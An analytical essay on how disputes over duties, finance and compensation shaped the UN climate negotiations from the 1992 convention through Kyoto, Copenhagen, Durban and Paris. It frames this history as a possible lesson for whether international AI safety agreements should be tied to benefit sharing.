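# Disputes over fairness and money in climate treaty talks, and what they suggest for AI safety agreements

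## How the UN climate treaty divides duties and reaches decisions

Governments have negotiated over climate change under the same United Nations treaty since 1992. Much of the argument has been about which countries must cut their emissions, which must pay, and which owe compensation for damage. By a common account, these disputes slowed the climate agreements. Some people who work on AI governance see this history as a warning for AI safety agreements, in which states would set common rules for building and testing the most capable AI systems. The question is whether tying such agreements to redistribution would slow them too.

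The claim is that climate agreements were late or weak because poorer states asked for money and lighter duties and richer states resisted. On this view, an AI safety agreement that also had to settle who gains from AI would go the same way, so governments should agree on safety first and leave benefit sharing to other talks. Benefit sharing means giving other states access to a resource or technology, or to the income from it. With AI, that could mean computing power, use of the models or a share of the profits. A call for benefit sharing is one kind of distributive demand, meaning a demand that a treaty allot costs, money, technology or compensation between richer and poorer states.

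### Who must act and who pays

The climate treaty is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The abbreviation also refers to the treaty's secretariat in Bonn. According to the *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC*, a handbook from the research institute IIED, governments adopted the treaty in New York on 9 May 1992, opened it for signature at the Rio Earth Summit that June, and saw it enter into force in March 1994. The parties (the states that have joined the treaty) accepted some general duties and a common objective of keeping greenhouse gases in the air below a dangerous level. They left stricter duties to later treaties. Two have followed, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015.

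The parties meet each year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). COP1 took place in Berlin in 1995 and COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. The treaty has 198 parties, still including the United States, whose withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, as the Spanish outlet OKDIARIO reported in *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*.

Under Article 3.1 of the treaty, the parties should protect the climate in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and the developed countries "should take the lead" (United Nations, 1992). All states must act, but they need not all do the same. The phrase contains two reasons for asking more of rich countries. One is their past conduct, since the largest share of historical emissions, according to the preamble, came from developed countries. The other is their means. In 1992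 both reasons applied to much the same countries, but this could change because a country can grow rich with only a short record of emissions. Article 3.1 has no rule for weighing one reason against the other.

Under Article 4.1, all parties must publish inventories of their emissions, run national programmes to limit them, and cooperate on technology and research, taking into account their differentiated responsibilities. None has to reach a particular emissions level. Article 4.2 puts a heavier duty on the countries listed in Annex I, which must adopt policies to limit their emissions and report on them in detail, with the non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels.

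Under Article 4.3, the developed countries in a second, shorter list, Annex II, "shall provide new and additional financial resources" to developing countries. This money covers the full cost of the reports that developing countries must file and the "agreed full incremental costs" of their measures against climate change. Incremental cost is the extra cost of the cleaner choice. If a wind farm costs, say, $10 million more than the coal plant a country would otherwise have built, the donors owe the $10 million and the country pays the rest. The treaty sets no total and gives no formula for dividing the bill among the donors beyond a reference to "appropriate burden sharing", so the parties have had to negotiate every figure since.

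Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on the effective implementation by developed country Parties of their commitments" on finance and technology, and economic development and the end of poverty remain developing countries' "first and overriding priorities". Most of the duties around this sentence use "shall" rather than "will", so it can be read as a forecast or as a condition. Developing countries have a strong interest in reading it as a condition. According to Down To Earth's *COP31*, India and the Like-Minded Developing Countries group followed the same logic in Antalya, where they opposed new targets set from above without adequate finance. Article 4.7 also makes it hard to assign blame afterwards, because a developing country that has done little can point to money that never came, while a donor that has paid little can point to how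 little the recipient did.

### The 1992 lists

Both annexes simply list countries by name. Annex I contains the industrialised countries of the West, Japan, Australia and New Zealand, along with Russia, Ukraine, Poland and other countries then moving from planned to market economies. Annex II leaves out the countries that were changing economic systems, so they had to limit emissions but did not have to pay. Parties not listed in Annex I, including China, India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, are called non-Annex I countries.

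Since the lists contain no threshold of income or emissions, a country does not change category as it grows richer. Article 4.2 provided for one review of the names, by the end of 1998, and allowed changes only "with the approval of the Party concerned". A country may also volunteer for the Annex I duties. An amendment that took effect in 1998 added six European countries to Annex I, and Turkey left Annex II in 2002, which ended its duty to pay. The drafters recorded in the preamble that they expected developing countries' share of global emissions to grow "to meet their social and development needs". But they provided no way to add a country to the list without its consent, and a country that stands to take on costs has little reason to agree.

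### What the money is for

Negotiators argue about money under several headings. One is climate finance, money that helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. An example is a grant for the extra cost of a wind farm in a poor country. The convention first channeled such grants through the Global Environment Facility, a fund under two UN agencies and the World Bank.

Adaptation is action to reduce the harm from a climate that is already changing, such as setting up a warning system so that families can leave before a river floods. Money for adaptation is one part of climate finance, and Article 4.4 obliges the Annex II countries to help particularly vulnerable countries with the cost.

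Loss and damage is the climate harm that neither cutting emissions nor adapting avoids, such as the loss of houses to a flood despite a warning. The convention does not use the phrase. Article 4.8 comes closest, listing insurance among the actions that parties should consider for vulnerable countries. A fund for loss and damage now exists, and by the Antalya conference it had received 176 requests from 119 developing countries for about $2.8 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

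Donor countries benefit more from some kinds of climate aid than from others. A wind farm in a poor country reduces emissions that would have warmed the donor's climate too. A warning system or a rebuilt village mostly helps the people who live there, so a self-interested donor has less reason to pay for it.

### Decisions without a vote

The parties decide by consensus, which in UN practice means that no party states an objection when the chair puts a text to the final meeting. They never chose this as the permanent rule. The convention left the first COP to adopt rules of procedure by consensus. The secretariat's draft included a voting rule, rule 42, that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority as a last resort, as is common in UN treaties.

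Joanna Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, describes how countries failed to agree on a voting rule by the end of COP1. Oil-exporting states, principally Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, insisted on consensus for all decisions of substance. Lobbyists linked to fossil-fuel interests advised them and passed notes to their delegations during meetings. Depledge quotes two lawyers writing at the time who thought that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted to be able to block any strong treaty on emissions. Countries also disagreed about how to make financial decisions. Donor countries, especially the United States and France, wanted consensus, while developing countries wanted a vote, which they would have won. Some negotiators proposed a double majority, one of donors and one of recipients, but the United States and some EU countries still insisted on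 consensus. The oil exporters then proposed a three-fourths majority for all decisions, including financial ones, knowing that the donors could not accept it.

The parties have applied the draft rules except rule 42 ever since, as the UNFCCC secretariat set out in a document after COP1, and the same rules serve the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, as SPREP, the Pacific islands' environmental organisation, explains. COP30 in 2025 again agreed to go on without rule 42 and passed the question to COP31, according to the UNFCCC page on the session. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the Antalya negotiations, complained afterwards that "you also need consensus to change consensus", as quoted in National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*. The parties can, however, amend the convention itself by a three-fourths vote, and Papua New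 Guinea and Mexico proposed in 2011 to introduce voting that way. An amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so the voting rule could have applied to some states but not others. The proposal never gathered enough support, and the parties put it aside again on the opening day in Antalya, as Goodfellow (2026) recorded in *The COP we need*.

It is unclear how many objections amount to a veto. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican president of the COP overruled Bolivia, the only country objecting. In Doha two years later, the Qatari president declared the decisions adopted while Russia was asking to speak. But in Katowice in 2018, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States refused to "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming, and the text was not adopted. Russia failed to block the decisions in Doha but helped block the text in Katowice, so the size of the objecting country does not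 settle the matter. Much seems to depend on who is chairing.

The parties also need consensus on what to discuss. If they cannot agree on an agenda item, the chair may propose leaving it out or holding it over to the next session, according to a UNFCCC guide for presiding officers (2017). This practice helps rich states that want to avoid discussing compensation as much as it helps oil exporters that want to avoid discussing oil.

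At COP31 in Antalya, the Turkish and Australian leadership drafted an "Antalya Pact" as the cover decision, the overall political text that a COP may adopt besides its decisions on single agenda items. The pact failed when the conference's Turkish president, Murat Kurum, said, "It seems that there are parties that object to this text" (Xinhua, *Extended COP31 concludes in Türkiye without overarching deal*, 2026). Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) lists the EU, Panama and the Marshall Islands among the objectors. The parties still agreed on 36 separate agenda items, because an objection to one text does not stop the others.

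### Stalling, thinning and their causes

One way an objection can damage an agreement is by stalling it, so that it is not reached, or does not take effect, when due. At the preparatory talks in Bonn in June 2026, negotiators could not finish a text on the global goal on adaptation. They applied rule 16, which carries unfinished business to the next session, and so deferred the text to Antalya, as Power Shift Africa's *What is Rule 16 of the UNFCCC?* described. The parties adopted a decision on the goal there five months later.

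Thinning means that the parties reach agreement by weakening, postponing or dropping duties. In Glasgow in 2021, after objections mainly from China, India and South Africa, the parties changed a call for the "phaseout" of coal to "phase down" at the last minute, and then adopted the text. Depledge writes that over the years the parties have abandoned, diluted or deferred "countless decisions" because of a handful of objections. Parties can also thin a text and still fail to adopt it. The Antalya draft of 16 November contained options on moving away from fossil fuels and a proposed $120 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. Down To Earth reported that both were gone from the draft of 19 November. The conference closed three days later without adopting the pact.

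It is harder to tell when a distributive demand caused the damage. Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026) counted climate finance, "as ever", among the greatest sources of tension between developed and developing countries. A constant dispute will be present whenever talks fail, so its presence doesn't show that it caused the failure.

Timing gives some evidence of whether a demand over shares delayed an agreement. If it did, the rest of the agreement should have been nearly ready when the demand held it up, and the deadline should have slipped while that dispute was open. If other parts were just as far from agreement, the demand may not have caused any delay. Timing doesn't settle why rule 42 failed, because the oil exporters' objection and the quarrel between donors and recipients were both unresolved when COP1 met.

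The blocking states' demands at COP 31 suggest that disputes over distribution contributed to the failure of the Antalya pact, but that complaints about money were not the main thing that stopped it. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report that many developing countries disliked what the pact offered on finance but were willing to adopt it. Their account, from the Third World Network, which argues from the developing countries' side, blames the EU's insistence on wording about fossil fuels. The EU did say that it could not support a text that failed to acknowledge the role of fossil fuels, but sources in the conference presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted such a reference and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade. Panama had threatened to withhold consensus over a list of points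 that included climate finance.

The change that produced a deal is usually the best evidence of what had been blocking it. If the parties sign soon after a new offer of money, and the rest of the text has hardly changed, money was probably the obstacle. If they sign once a duty to cut emissions has been dropped, the duty was the obstacle, whatever the delegates had been saying about finance. The parties have not agreed on rule 42 in three decades, though one can ask what a settlement between donors and recipients would have done. The double majority would have ended their dispute over votes on money, but Saudi Arabia and Kuwait would still have had their reason to refuse a vote on emissions.

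## Kyoto: exempting developing countries and losing the United States

The 1995 Berlin conference left the voting rule open, but the parties agreed that the 1992 aim of returning Annex I emissions to 1990 levels was inadequate. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, gave them until COP3 in 1997 to write a protocol or another legal instrument with numerical limits on Annex I countries' emissions for dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. Countries outside Annex I would take on no new commitments. The parties repeated this promise when they adopted the Kyoto Protocol, according to the United Nations record of that session.

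Developing countries had refused binding limits in Berlin for reasons familiar from the convention. India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1* lists these as rich countries' historical responsibility and developing countries' poverty and lack of money. The argument about money applied much better to Bangladesh than to Singapore or Saudi Arabia, but the mandate exempted all three. Some developing countries also wanted rich countries to make large cuts. India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* (1996) reported that the parties agreed to consider a proposal from the small island states that industrialised countries cut their emissions by 20% by 2005.

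### The Senate's conditions

On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against a treaty on the Berlin terms. Five senators did not vote, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, sponsored the resolution, and 63 colleagues from both parties co-sponsored it.

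The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually called the Byrd-Hagel resolution, advised the government not to sign any climate agreement that set new emission limits for Annex I countries without "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same compliance period, or that "would result in serious harm to the economy of the United States". The resolution had no legal force, but a president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The vote was therefore a warning to Bill Clinton's administration that the Senate might reject such an agreement.

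The first condition required less than equal treatment. A limit that let China's emissions grow for years would have met it, if the limit was specific and covered the same period. The Berlin Mandate ruled out even a limit of that kind. The State Department planned to take up limits for developing countries only after Kyoto, and the senators complained about this sequence in the resolution's preamble. American negotiators therefore went to Kyoto bound by a mandate that the Senate had rejected.

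The parties adopted the protocol on 11 December 1997, on the schedule they had set in Berlin. Under Article 3.1, the Annex I countries would together bring their emissions at least 5% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. The rich countries bargained over their individual targets, which varied considerably. The European Community accepted a cut of 8%, the United States 7%, and Japan and Canada 6%. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 level, and Australia could go 8% above it. Developing countries received no targets.

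The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush wrote to four Republican senators that he opposed it because it exempted most of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. The Senate had raised both objections in 1997.

Up to this point the exemption had not stalled the talks. The parties met their deadline, probably more easily because the mandate had excluded the hardest question from the negotiations. The exemption caused problems later, when countries decided whether to join.

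### Why Russia could decide

Under Article 25, the protocol could take effect only after at least 55 parties to the convention had ratified it, including Annex I countries that together accounted for at least 55% of Annex I's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. These thresholds prevented a few countries, or many small emitters, from bringing the treaty into force on their own.

The United Nations printed the protocol with official emission figures for the 34 Annex I parties that had reported by the day of adoption. The United States accounted for 36.1% of the total, Russia 17.4%, Japan 8.5% and Germany 7.4%.

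| Annex I countries that ratify | Share of Annex I's 1990 emissions | Above 55%? |
|---|---|---|
| All except Russia | 82.6% | Yes |
| All except the United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| All except the United States and Japan | 55.3% | Just |
| All except the United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

While the United States was expected to join, no country could block the protocol alone, and Russia could have stayed out without stopping it from taking effect. After the United States pulled out, the others had only 8.9 percentage points to spare, and Russia's share was almost twice that. Australia's refusal took away another 2.1 points, which made Japan and Germany indispensable too. Japan and the EU states ratified in 2002, which left the decision to Russia.

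Russia's parliament agreed to ratify in late 2004, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005. Even by December 2007, the ratifying countries accounted for 61.6% of the 1990 emissions, and would have accounted for only 44.2% without Russia, according to the encyclopedia entry *Kyoto Protocol*. The Russian government had used this leverage. In May 2004 the EU settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said on the same occasion that Russia would speed up ratification.

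The American exit clearly delayed the protocol, though by less than the seven years between adoption and entry into force. The parties had left many of the rules unfinished in Kyoto, including those for emissions trading and for counting the carbon that forests and soils absorb. They completed these rules in the Marrakesh Accords of November 2001, and the ratifications followed, according to a United Nations legal history. Only the wait after Marrakesh, a little over three years, can be attributed to the missing American share of emissions. The protocol still took effect almost three years before the first target period began, so the delay did not shorten the time that any country's target applied.

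The loss of coverage was more serious. Countries with binding targets produced only about a quarter of world emissions during the first period, though estimates vary somewhat with the gases and the year counted. US participation would have raised that share to about two fifths, but the share from countries without targets was growing. The senators had predicted in 1997 that developing countries' emissions would pass those of the industrialised countries as early as 2015. China alone overtook the United States as the largest emitter in 2007.

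### The second period

At Doha in December 2012 the parties agreed on a second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020. Canada was about to leave the protocol, and Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in but took no new targets. The countries with new targets were mainly the EU members, a few other European countries and Australia, which together produced roughly 15% of world emissions or a little less. Japan's and Russia's objection partly resembled the earlier American one, as they saw little point in another round that bound neither the United States nor China.

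The Doha Amendment needed acceptance by 144 states, three quarters of the protocol's parties, as the UNFCCC page on the amendment explains. It had 95 by the end of 2017, according to IISD's *Doha Amendment Reaches 95 Ratifications*. Nigeria became the 144th, hours before the deadline, in what Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020) called a "last-minute scramble". The United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020) records that the conditions were met on 2 October 2020 and that the amendment took effect on 31 December. That was the last day of the period it covered, a little over eight years after its adoption.

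The eight-year delay probably had less to do with the dispute over shares than with which countries had to ratify the amendment. Fewer than 40 countries had targets in the second period, so more than 100 of the acceptances had to come from governments that the amendment did not require to cut emissions. They had not opposed it, but they had little reason to hurry. The EU, meanwhile, was already cutting its emissions under its own laws. The dispute did its damage earlier, in 2012, when several large emitters declined to take part.

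### Whether the lists hardened the two camps

A common complaint about Kyoto is that it turned a provisional list of countries into two opposing camps. In 1998 Argentina and Kazakhstan proposed to take on emission targets, which would have meant joining Annex I. Other developing countries fiercely opposed this because they feared it would set a precedent for commitments by all of them, and neither country joined. The episode gives the complaint some support, but rich and poor countries had quarrelled in the UN long before 1992 and might have acted the same way without any annexes.

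Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa (2012), in *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations*, tried to separate the effect of the lists from that of the countries' own circumstances. Their "constructed peer group" hypothesis is that a treaty body creates new lines of conflict when it sorts its members into groups with different duties. Members of the exempt group come to share an interest in keeping the exemption, while the other members come to share an interest in ending it. Delegates also meet within their groups, grow used to one another and arrive at the general talks with their positions already fixed.

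They used the daily reports of the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, a news service that covers the UN talks, for about 90 days of negotiation between December 2007 and December 2009. They counted each time one country openly supported another, such as when Japan backed an EU proposal on carbon capture in June 2008. The counts covered support from 173 countries and coalitions for nine recipients: the EU, the United States, Russia, China, India, Saudi Arabia, Tuvalu, the African Group and the Alliance of Small Island States. They then divided the total by the number of times the recipient had spoken, because a delegation that speaks 540 times, as the EU's did, has far more chances to receive support than one that speaks four times.

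The regressions controlled for income, emissions, population, political freedom, vulnerability to climate change and other traits. Annex I membership still made a statistically significant difference for seven of the nine recipients, always in the expected direction. Annex I countries supported Russia's statements about 4 percentage points more often than other countries did, and China's about half a point less often. Half a point is a meaningful difference because the average country supported less than 1% of what any of the nine said. The effect was not significant for the United States or for Saudi Arabia, which few countries of either group supported.

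In a stricter test, Castro and colleagues compared each Annex I country only with the five most similar countries outside the list. Few countries have a close match on the other side, so the sample shrank to about 39. The estimated effects were mostly larger but less certain, and those for the EU, China and the Alliance of Small Island States were no longer significant. The effect for Russia remained the strongest, perhaps because some countries have old ties to Moscow that the controls would hardly capture. The data leave out individual EU members, so several of the poorer Annex I countries that remain are Russia's neighbours, such as Ukraine.

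The study has two further limits. It covers only meetings open to observers, while the real bargaining takes place in closed ones. It also starts fifteen years after the lists were drawn up, so it has no earlier period for comparison. Castro and colleagues therefore conclude cautiously that the lists widened the existing divide, but they found no sign that the effect on outcomes had been "disastrous".

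Castro and Kammerer (2021), in *The institutionalization of a cleavage*, coded 62,097 interactions between 213 countries and coalitions from the first COP in 1995 to 2013. They recorded disagreement as well as support, and about five in six interactions were cooperative. In a 1999 exchange, the EU suggested wider participation after the first Kyoto period, and China and India replied that Annex I countries had the main responsibility. Castro and Kammerer coded this as conflict with the EU and cooperation between China and India. Their statistical model also accounted for how each pair of countries, and their friends and opponents, had behaved before.

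Two countries on the same side of the Annex I divide were between 7 and 27 per cent more likely to interact cooperatively than two countries on different sides, depending on the group and the topic. The effect was larger outside Annex I, even though that group is much more mixed. It was also larger on cutting emissions, where the exemption was at stake, than on other topics. Castro and Kammerer found that cooperation within each camp did not increase over time, as it should have if delegates had simply grown into a group. Material interest explains the pattern better, because the exemption was worth money and the countries that held it defended it together.

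This helps explain the story about Argentina, but the two studies support a narrower claim than "the lists hardened the camps". The gap is visible from 1995 and does not widen steadily. Part of it may also be due to the G77, the developing countries' coalition in the UN, which was founded in 1964 and has nearly the same members as the non-Annex I group. When Castro and Kammerer counted the G77 as a separate coalition, the effect of the lists weakened but did not disappear.

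### Exemption or cost

The simplest explanation for the American refusal is that the exemption caused it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the protocol, argued in *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* that "Kyoto was never ratified because it violated Byrd-Hagel". Susan Biniaz, who spent many years as a climate lawyer at the State Department and does not oppose climate treaties, also reads the resolution in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel* as chiefly a protest against binding limits for developed countries alone. The vote is good evidence too, because senators who wanted action on climate change, such as John Kerry, voted with those who wanted none, and the unequal treatment was the objection they could share.

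Considerable evidence also suggests that cost alone would have been enough to keep the United States out. The resolution's two conditions are joined by "or", so a protocol that bound China and India could still have failed the second, on economic harm. The senators attributed the expected harm both to the unequal treatment and to "the level of required emission reductions". On the day of the vote, a senator placed in the Congressional Record (1997) an article by Jack Kemp, the 1996 Republican vice-presidential candidate, that presented the resolution as a stand against economic damage. American emissions were by then well above their 1990 level and rising, so a cut to 7% below it would have been expensive whatever China did.

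Domestic policy offers a partial test of whether the United States objected to Kyoto's cost or to its exemption for developing countries, because a national law exempts no foreign country. In his letter rejecting Kyoto, Bush also dropped his campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from American power plants, and he gave the price of electricity as one reason. In October 2003 the Senate rejected, 43 to 55, a bill by John McCain and Joseph Lieberman for a modest national cap on emissions. A treaty would have needed 67 votes with all senators present. But a national cap would also have left Chinese competitors free of limits, and some senators probably voted against it for that reason. The two objections are hard to separate because the exemption added to the treaty's cost. American factories would have paid for their emissions while Chinese and Mexican ones would not.

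Still, power stations in Ohio do not compete with power stations in China, and the president refused to limit emissions from American power stations too. The United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice, although China has targets of its own under it. The exemption was most plausibly a real objection, and enough to block the treaty in 1997, when it turned a likely defeat into a unanimous vote. Even without the exemption, the treaty would probably have failed. A protocol with limits for large developing countries would have lost fewer senators, but it is hard to find the 67 who would have voted for it.

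Defenders of the Berlin terms reply instead that without the exemption, there would have been no protocol for the United States to reject. The rules support this argument. Under consensus, developing countries could have blocked the mandate in 1995 or the text in 1997. Even if all 38 countries with Kyoto targets had ratified, the protocol could not have taken effect until at least 17 countries without targets joined them. Since developing countries had refused binding limits in Berlin, it is reasonable to think most would have refused again in Kyoto.

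The exemption secured developing countries' consent and membership, but it did not limit their emissions. The reply is also a better defense of the exemption itself than of the form it took. Countries unwilling to accept limits had to be exempted in 1997, but there was little need to leave them without a practical way to accept limits later if they changed their minds. When Argentina volunteered to take on a limit, it could do so only by joining Annex I, which might have affected its aid and the pressure on other developing countries.

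## Copenhagen and Paris: from two lists of countries to one agreement

The first Kyoto targets ran out at the end of 2012, and governments had to agree well before then on what would follow. In Bali in December 2007, they set COP15 in Copenhagen, two years later, as the deadline. They wanted new targets for the countries already bound by Kyoto, some commitment from the United States, and some action from developing countries, whose emissions were growing fastest.

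Countries negotiated on two tracks. On the Kyoto track, a working group of the protocol's members discussed further targets for Annex I countries and little else. On the convention track, all parties discussed everyone's emissions, along with finance, adaptation and technology. This let the United States take part without joining Kyoto, and let developing countries discuss their emissions without giving up their exemption from targets.

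The parties disagreed about how the two tracks should end. Most rich countries wanted a single agreement covering all large emitters. Developing countries wanted to keep the Kyoto Protocol, with a new round of binding cuts for Annex I, and to have a separate outcome for everything else. Japan and the EU saw little sense in accepting binding cuts again while the United States and China had none, and developing countries feared losing the one treaty that obliged rich countries to cut emissions. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009*, the Kyoto group made little progress that year. The draft on the convention track grew to nearly 200 pages, with thousands of brackets marking disputed wording.

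The quarrel also took up a good part of the conference. On 14 December the African Group and the least developed countries, backed by the rest of the G77, called for a halt to nearly all talks except those on the rich countries' Kyoto targets, because ministers had been discussing only the convention track. Two days later the Danish hosts announced two compromise texts they had written. Developing countries objected that only the parties could write the texts, and the argument took a whole day of the final week.

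### The accord and its opponents

By then about 115 heads of state and government were arriving. On Friday 18 December about 25 leaders, ministers and other heads of delegation wrote a short political text called the Copenhagen Accord, which used neither of the two drafts. President Obama announced it to the press and left for Washington, and many delegates first read about it on the internet.

The accord aimed to keep warming below 2°C but set no target for world emissions and no date for them to peak. Each Annex I country would choose its own target and base year, and developing countries would list "actions", all by 31 January 2010. The rich countries also set a goal of mobilising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. In *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord*, written for the American Society of International Law, the international lawyer Daniel Bodansky thought the text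 began to break the "firewall" between the two groups of countries. China, India, Brazil and South Africa had agreed for the first time to put their national pledges into an international document and to let other countries examine them.

The Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, brought the accord to the full conference at three on Saturday morning and gave delegations an hour to read it. Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba and Nicaragua objected mainly to the procedure. Venezuela complained that nobody had given the Danes a mandate for such talks and that only 25 of 192 countries had taken part. Tuvalu also attacked the contents, saying the accord lacked a scientific basis, an international insurance mechanism and a guarantee that the Kyoto Protocol would continue. Sudan's delegate said that 2°C of warming would be a death sentence for Africa and called the $100 billion "a bribe".

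Bolivia made a distributive demand in the debate, that rich countries pay 6% of their GDP for adaptation, but the objectors were mostly turning down money on offer. Norway's delegate pointed out that developing countries had asked for that money. The objectors also didn't speak for poor countries in general, since the African Group, the least developed countries and the Alliance of Small Island States all wanted the conference to adopt the accord. Every developed country did too. The American delegate counted "five or six parties" against it.

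Britain proposed adopting the accord and recording the objections, but Rasmussen ruled that consensus did not allow this. After several more hours, and with the UN secretary-general's help, the parties settled on a one-sentence decision in which the conference "takes note of the Copenhagen Accord of 18 December 2009", as UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* records. Taking note of a document means acknowledging it without approving it, so neither the accord nor the fund it was supposed to create had clear standing. Papua New Guinea had asked on the opening day for decisions by a two-thirds majority, a rule under which the accord would have passed easily. A year later in Cancún, the parties adopted much of the accord's content as formal decisions, under a president who was willing to overrule Bolivia.

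Although the Copenhagen conference was seen as a failure, less than two months later, by 10 February 2010, more than 90 countries with over 80% of world emissions had sent the UN their plans or their support for the accord. Many of the plans were conditional or vague, but together they formed a list of self-chosen pledges covering most of the world's emissions.

### Durban: an agreement for all parties

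At COP17 in Durban in 2011, developing countries badly wanted a second round of Kyoto targets. The EU offered to accept one if every country agreed to negotiate a new, legally binding agreement by 2015. The small island states and the least developed countries supported the offer, but China and India resisted it.

The dispute was over the phrase "legal outcome". Common Dreams (2011) reported that India had inserted it into the draft at the last minute, and that the EU's climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, thought it made the plan legally meaningless. India's minister replied that she would not hand over "a blank cheque" and sign away the livelihoods of the poor before anyone knew what the new text would contain. The Third World Network reported that China, Pakistan, Egypt and the Philippines were among the countries that backed her, and that the United States opposed any reference to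 equity or to common but differentiated responsibilities. The decision mentions neither principle, but it places the new agreement "under the Convention", so developing countries could argue that the principles of 1992 still applied.

In the early hours of Sunday, the EU and India worked out a compromise in a huddle on the conference floor. The parties would negotiate "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force" that would be "applicable to all Parties", to be adopted by 2015 and take effect from 2020. The late start reassured China and India, whose existing pledges ran to 2020, but angered small island states and environmental groups. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 November* warned that other countries might use the third option as an "escape hatch" from a new protocol.

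The phrase "applicable to all" ended the Berlin Mandate's promise that countries outside Annex I would take on no new commitments. It didn't settle what each country would have to do, and it didn't change the annexes. In Durban, Russia asked for a periodic review of the lists, Saudi Arabia opposed it, and the parties postponed the matter. Two EU members joined Annex I at their own request, Malta in Copenhagen and Cyprus in Durban.

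The substance of the new agreement took shape two years later in Warsaw, where the parties invited every country to prepare its own plan for the period after 2020. The draft had called these plans "commitments", but China and India objected, and the parties changed the word to "contributions".

### The American-Chinese announcement

On 12 November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their countries' climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025. China would stop the growth of its carbon dioxide emissions around 2030, try to do so earlier, and raise the share of non-fossil energy to about 20%. Neither country's target was very demanding. China set a date for its emissions to peak but no maximum level, so they could rise a good deal before then.

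The announcement mattered because the two countries together produced more than a third of world emissions and had each used the other as a reason to refuse. It removed the most common American objection to climate treaties and gave other developing countries less reason to insist that emission targets were only for Annex I. China had also bargained for a commitment by the two presidents to an agreement that reflected common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, "in light of different national circumstances". The parties adopted this wording in Lima a month later and, almost unchanged, in Paris.

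### What Paris did to the 1992 wording

The Paris Agreement, which 196 parties adopted on 12 December 2015, contains no lists of countries. It mentions "developed" and "developing" country parties without defining either term, so South Korea, Singapore and Saudi Arabia can still call themselves developing countries, but no annex sets their duties.

Article 2.2 of the Paris Agreement repeats the principle in Article 3.1 of the convention, including equity, and adds "in the light of different national circumstances". With this addition, a country's responsibilities can change as its circumstances do, which the annexes did not allow. But the added words set no standard for judging those circumstances, and any government can cite its own as a reason for doing less. The Paris preamble does not repeat the convention's 1992 statement that the largest share of historical emissions came from developed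 countries.

Under the convention, the division between the two lists determined which duties a country had. Under the Paris Agreement, it mostly affects the content of the pledges, which each country writes for itself. Article 4.3 states that each new pledge "will" go beyond the last one and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition" and its differentiated responsibilities. So India and Germany have the same duty to make a pledge, but each decides what its responsibilities require.

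Article 4.4 keeps some of the distinction between the two groups. Developed countries "should continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets", which cover all sectors and lower total emissions. Developing countries should strengthen their efforts and "are encouraged" to move towards economy-wide targets over time. They can do so without changing category, whereas under Kyoto the comparable step for Argentina had meant joining Annex I.

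### "Shall" and "should"

The final draft, which the French presidency distributed on the last afternoon, had "shall" in the sentence about developed countries and "should" in the one about developing countries. In treaties, "shall" creates a legal duty and "should" a recommendation. American lawyers noticed the "shall" within minutes of reading the text. According to the American delegation, earlier drafts had said "should", and the secretary of state, John Kerry, told the conference president, Laurent Fabius, that the United States could not accept the change.

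Reopening the text in a full meeting was risky, because every delegation had something it wanted to change. Fabius treated "shall" as a mistake. While delegates waited in the hall, diplomats lobbied the countries most likely to object. A secretariat official then read out a list of small corrections, including "should" for "shall", and Fabius soon declared the agreement adopted. Nicaragua's delegate, who had wanted to speak before the adoption, criticised the agreement afterwards.

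The Obama administration cared about one verb because it planned to join the agreement without asking the Senate. In 2009, ASIL's *State of Play* already judged that the two-thirds majority for a climate treaty was not assured, and by 2015, when Republicans held 54 of the 100 seats, it was hopeless. But a president may join some international agreements on his own authority, especially when they add little to duties that the United States has already accepted. When the Senate approved the climate convention in 1992, its Foreign Relations Committee stated on record that any later agreement on binding targets and timetables would have to come back to the Senate. A legal duty to take on a national emission target would have looked very much like such an agreement. A duty for developed countries alone would also have revived the complaint of the Byrd-Hagel resolution.

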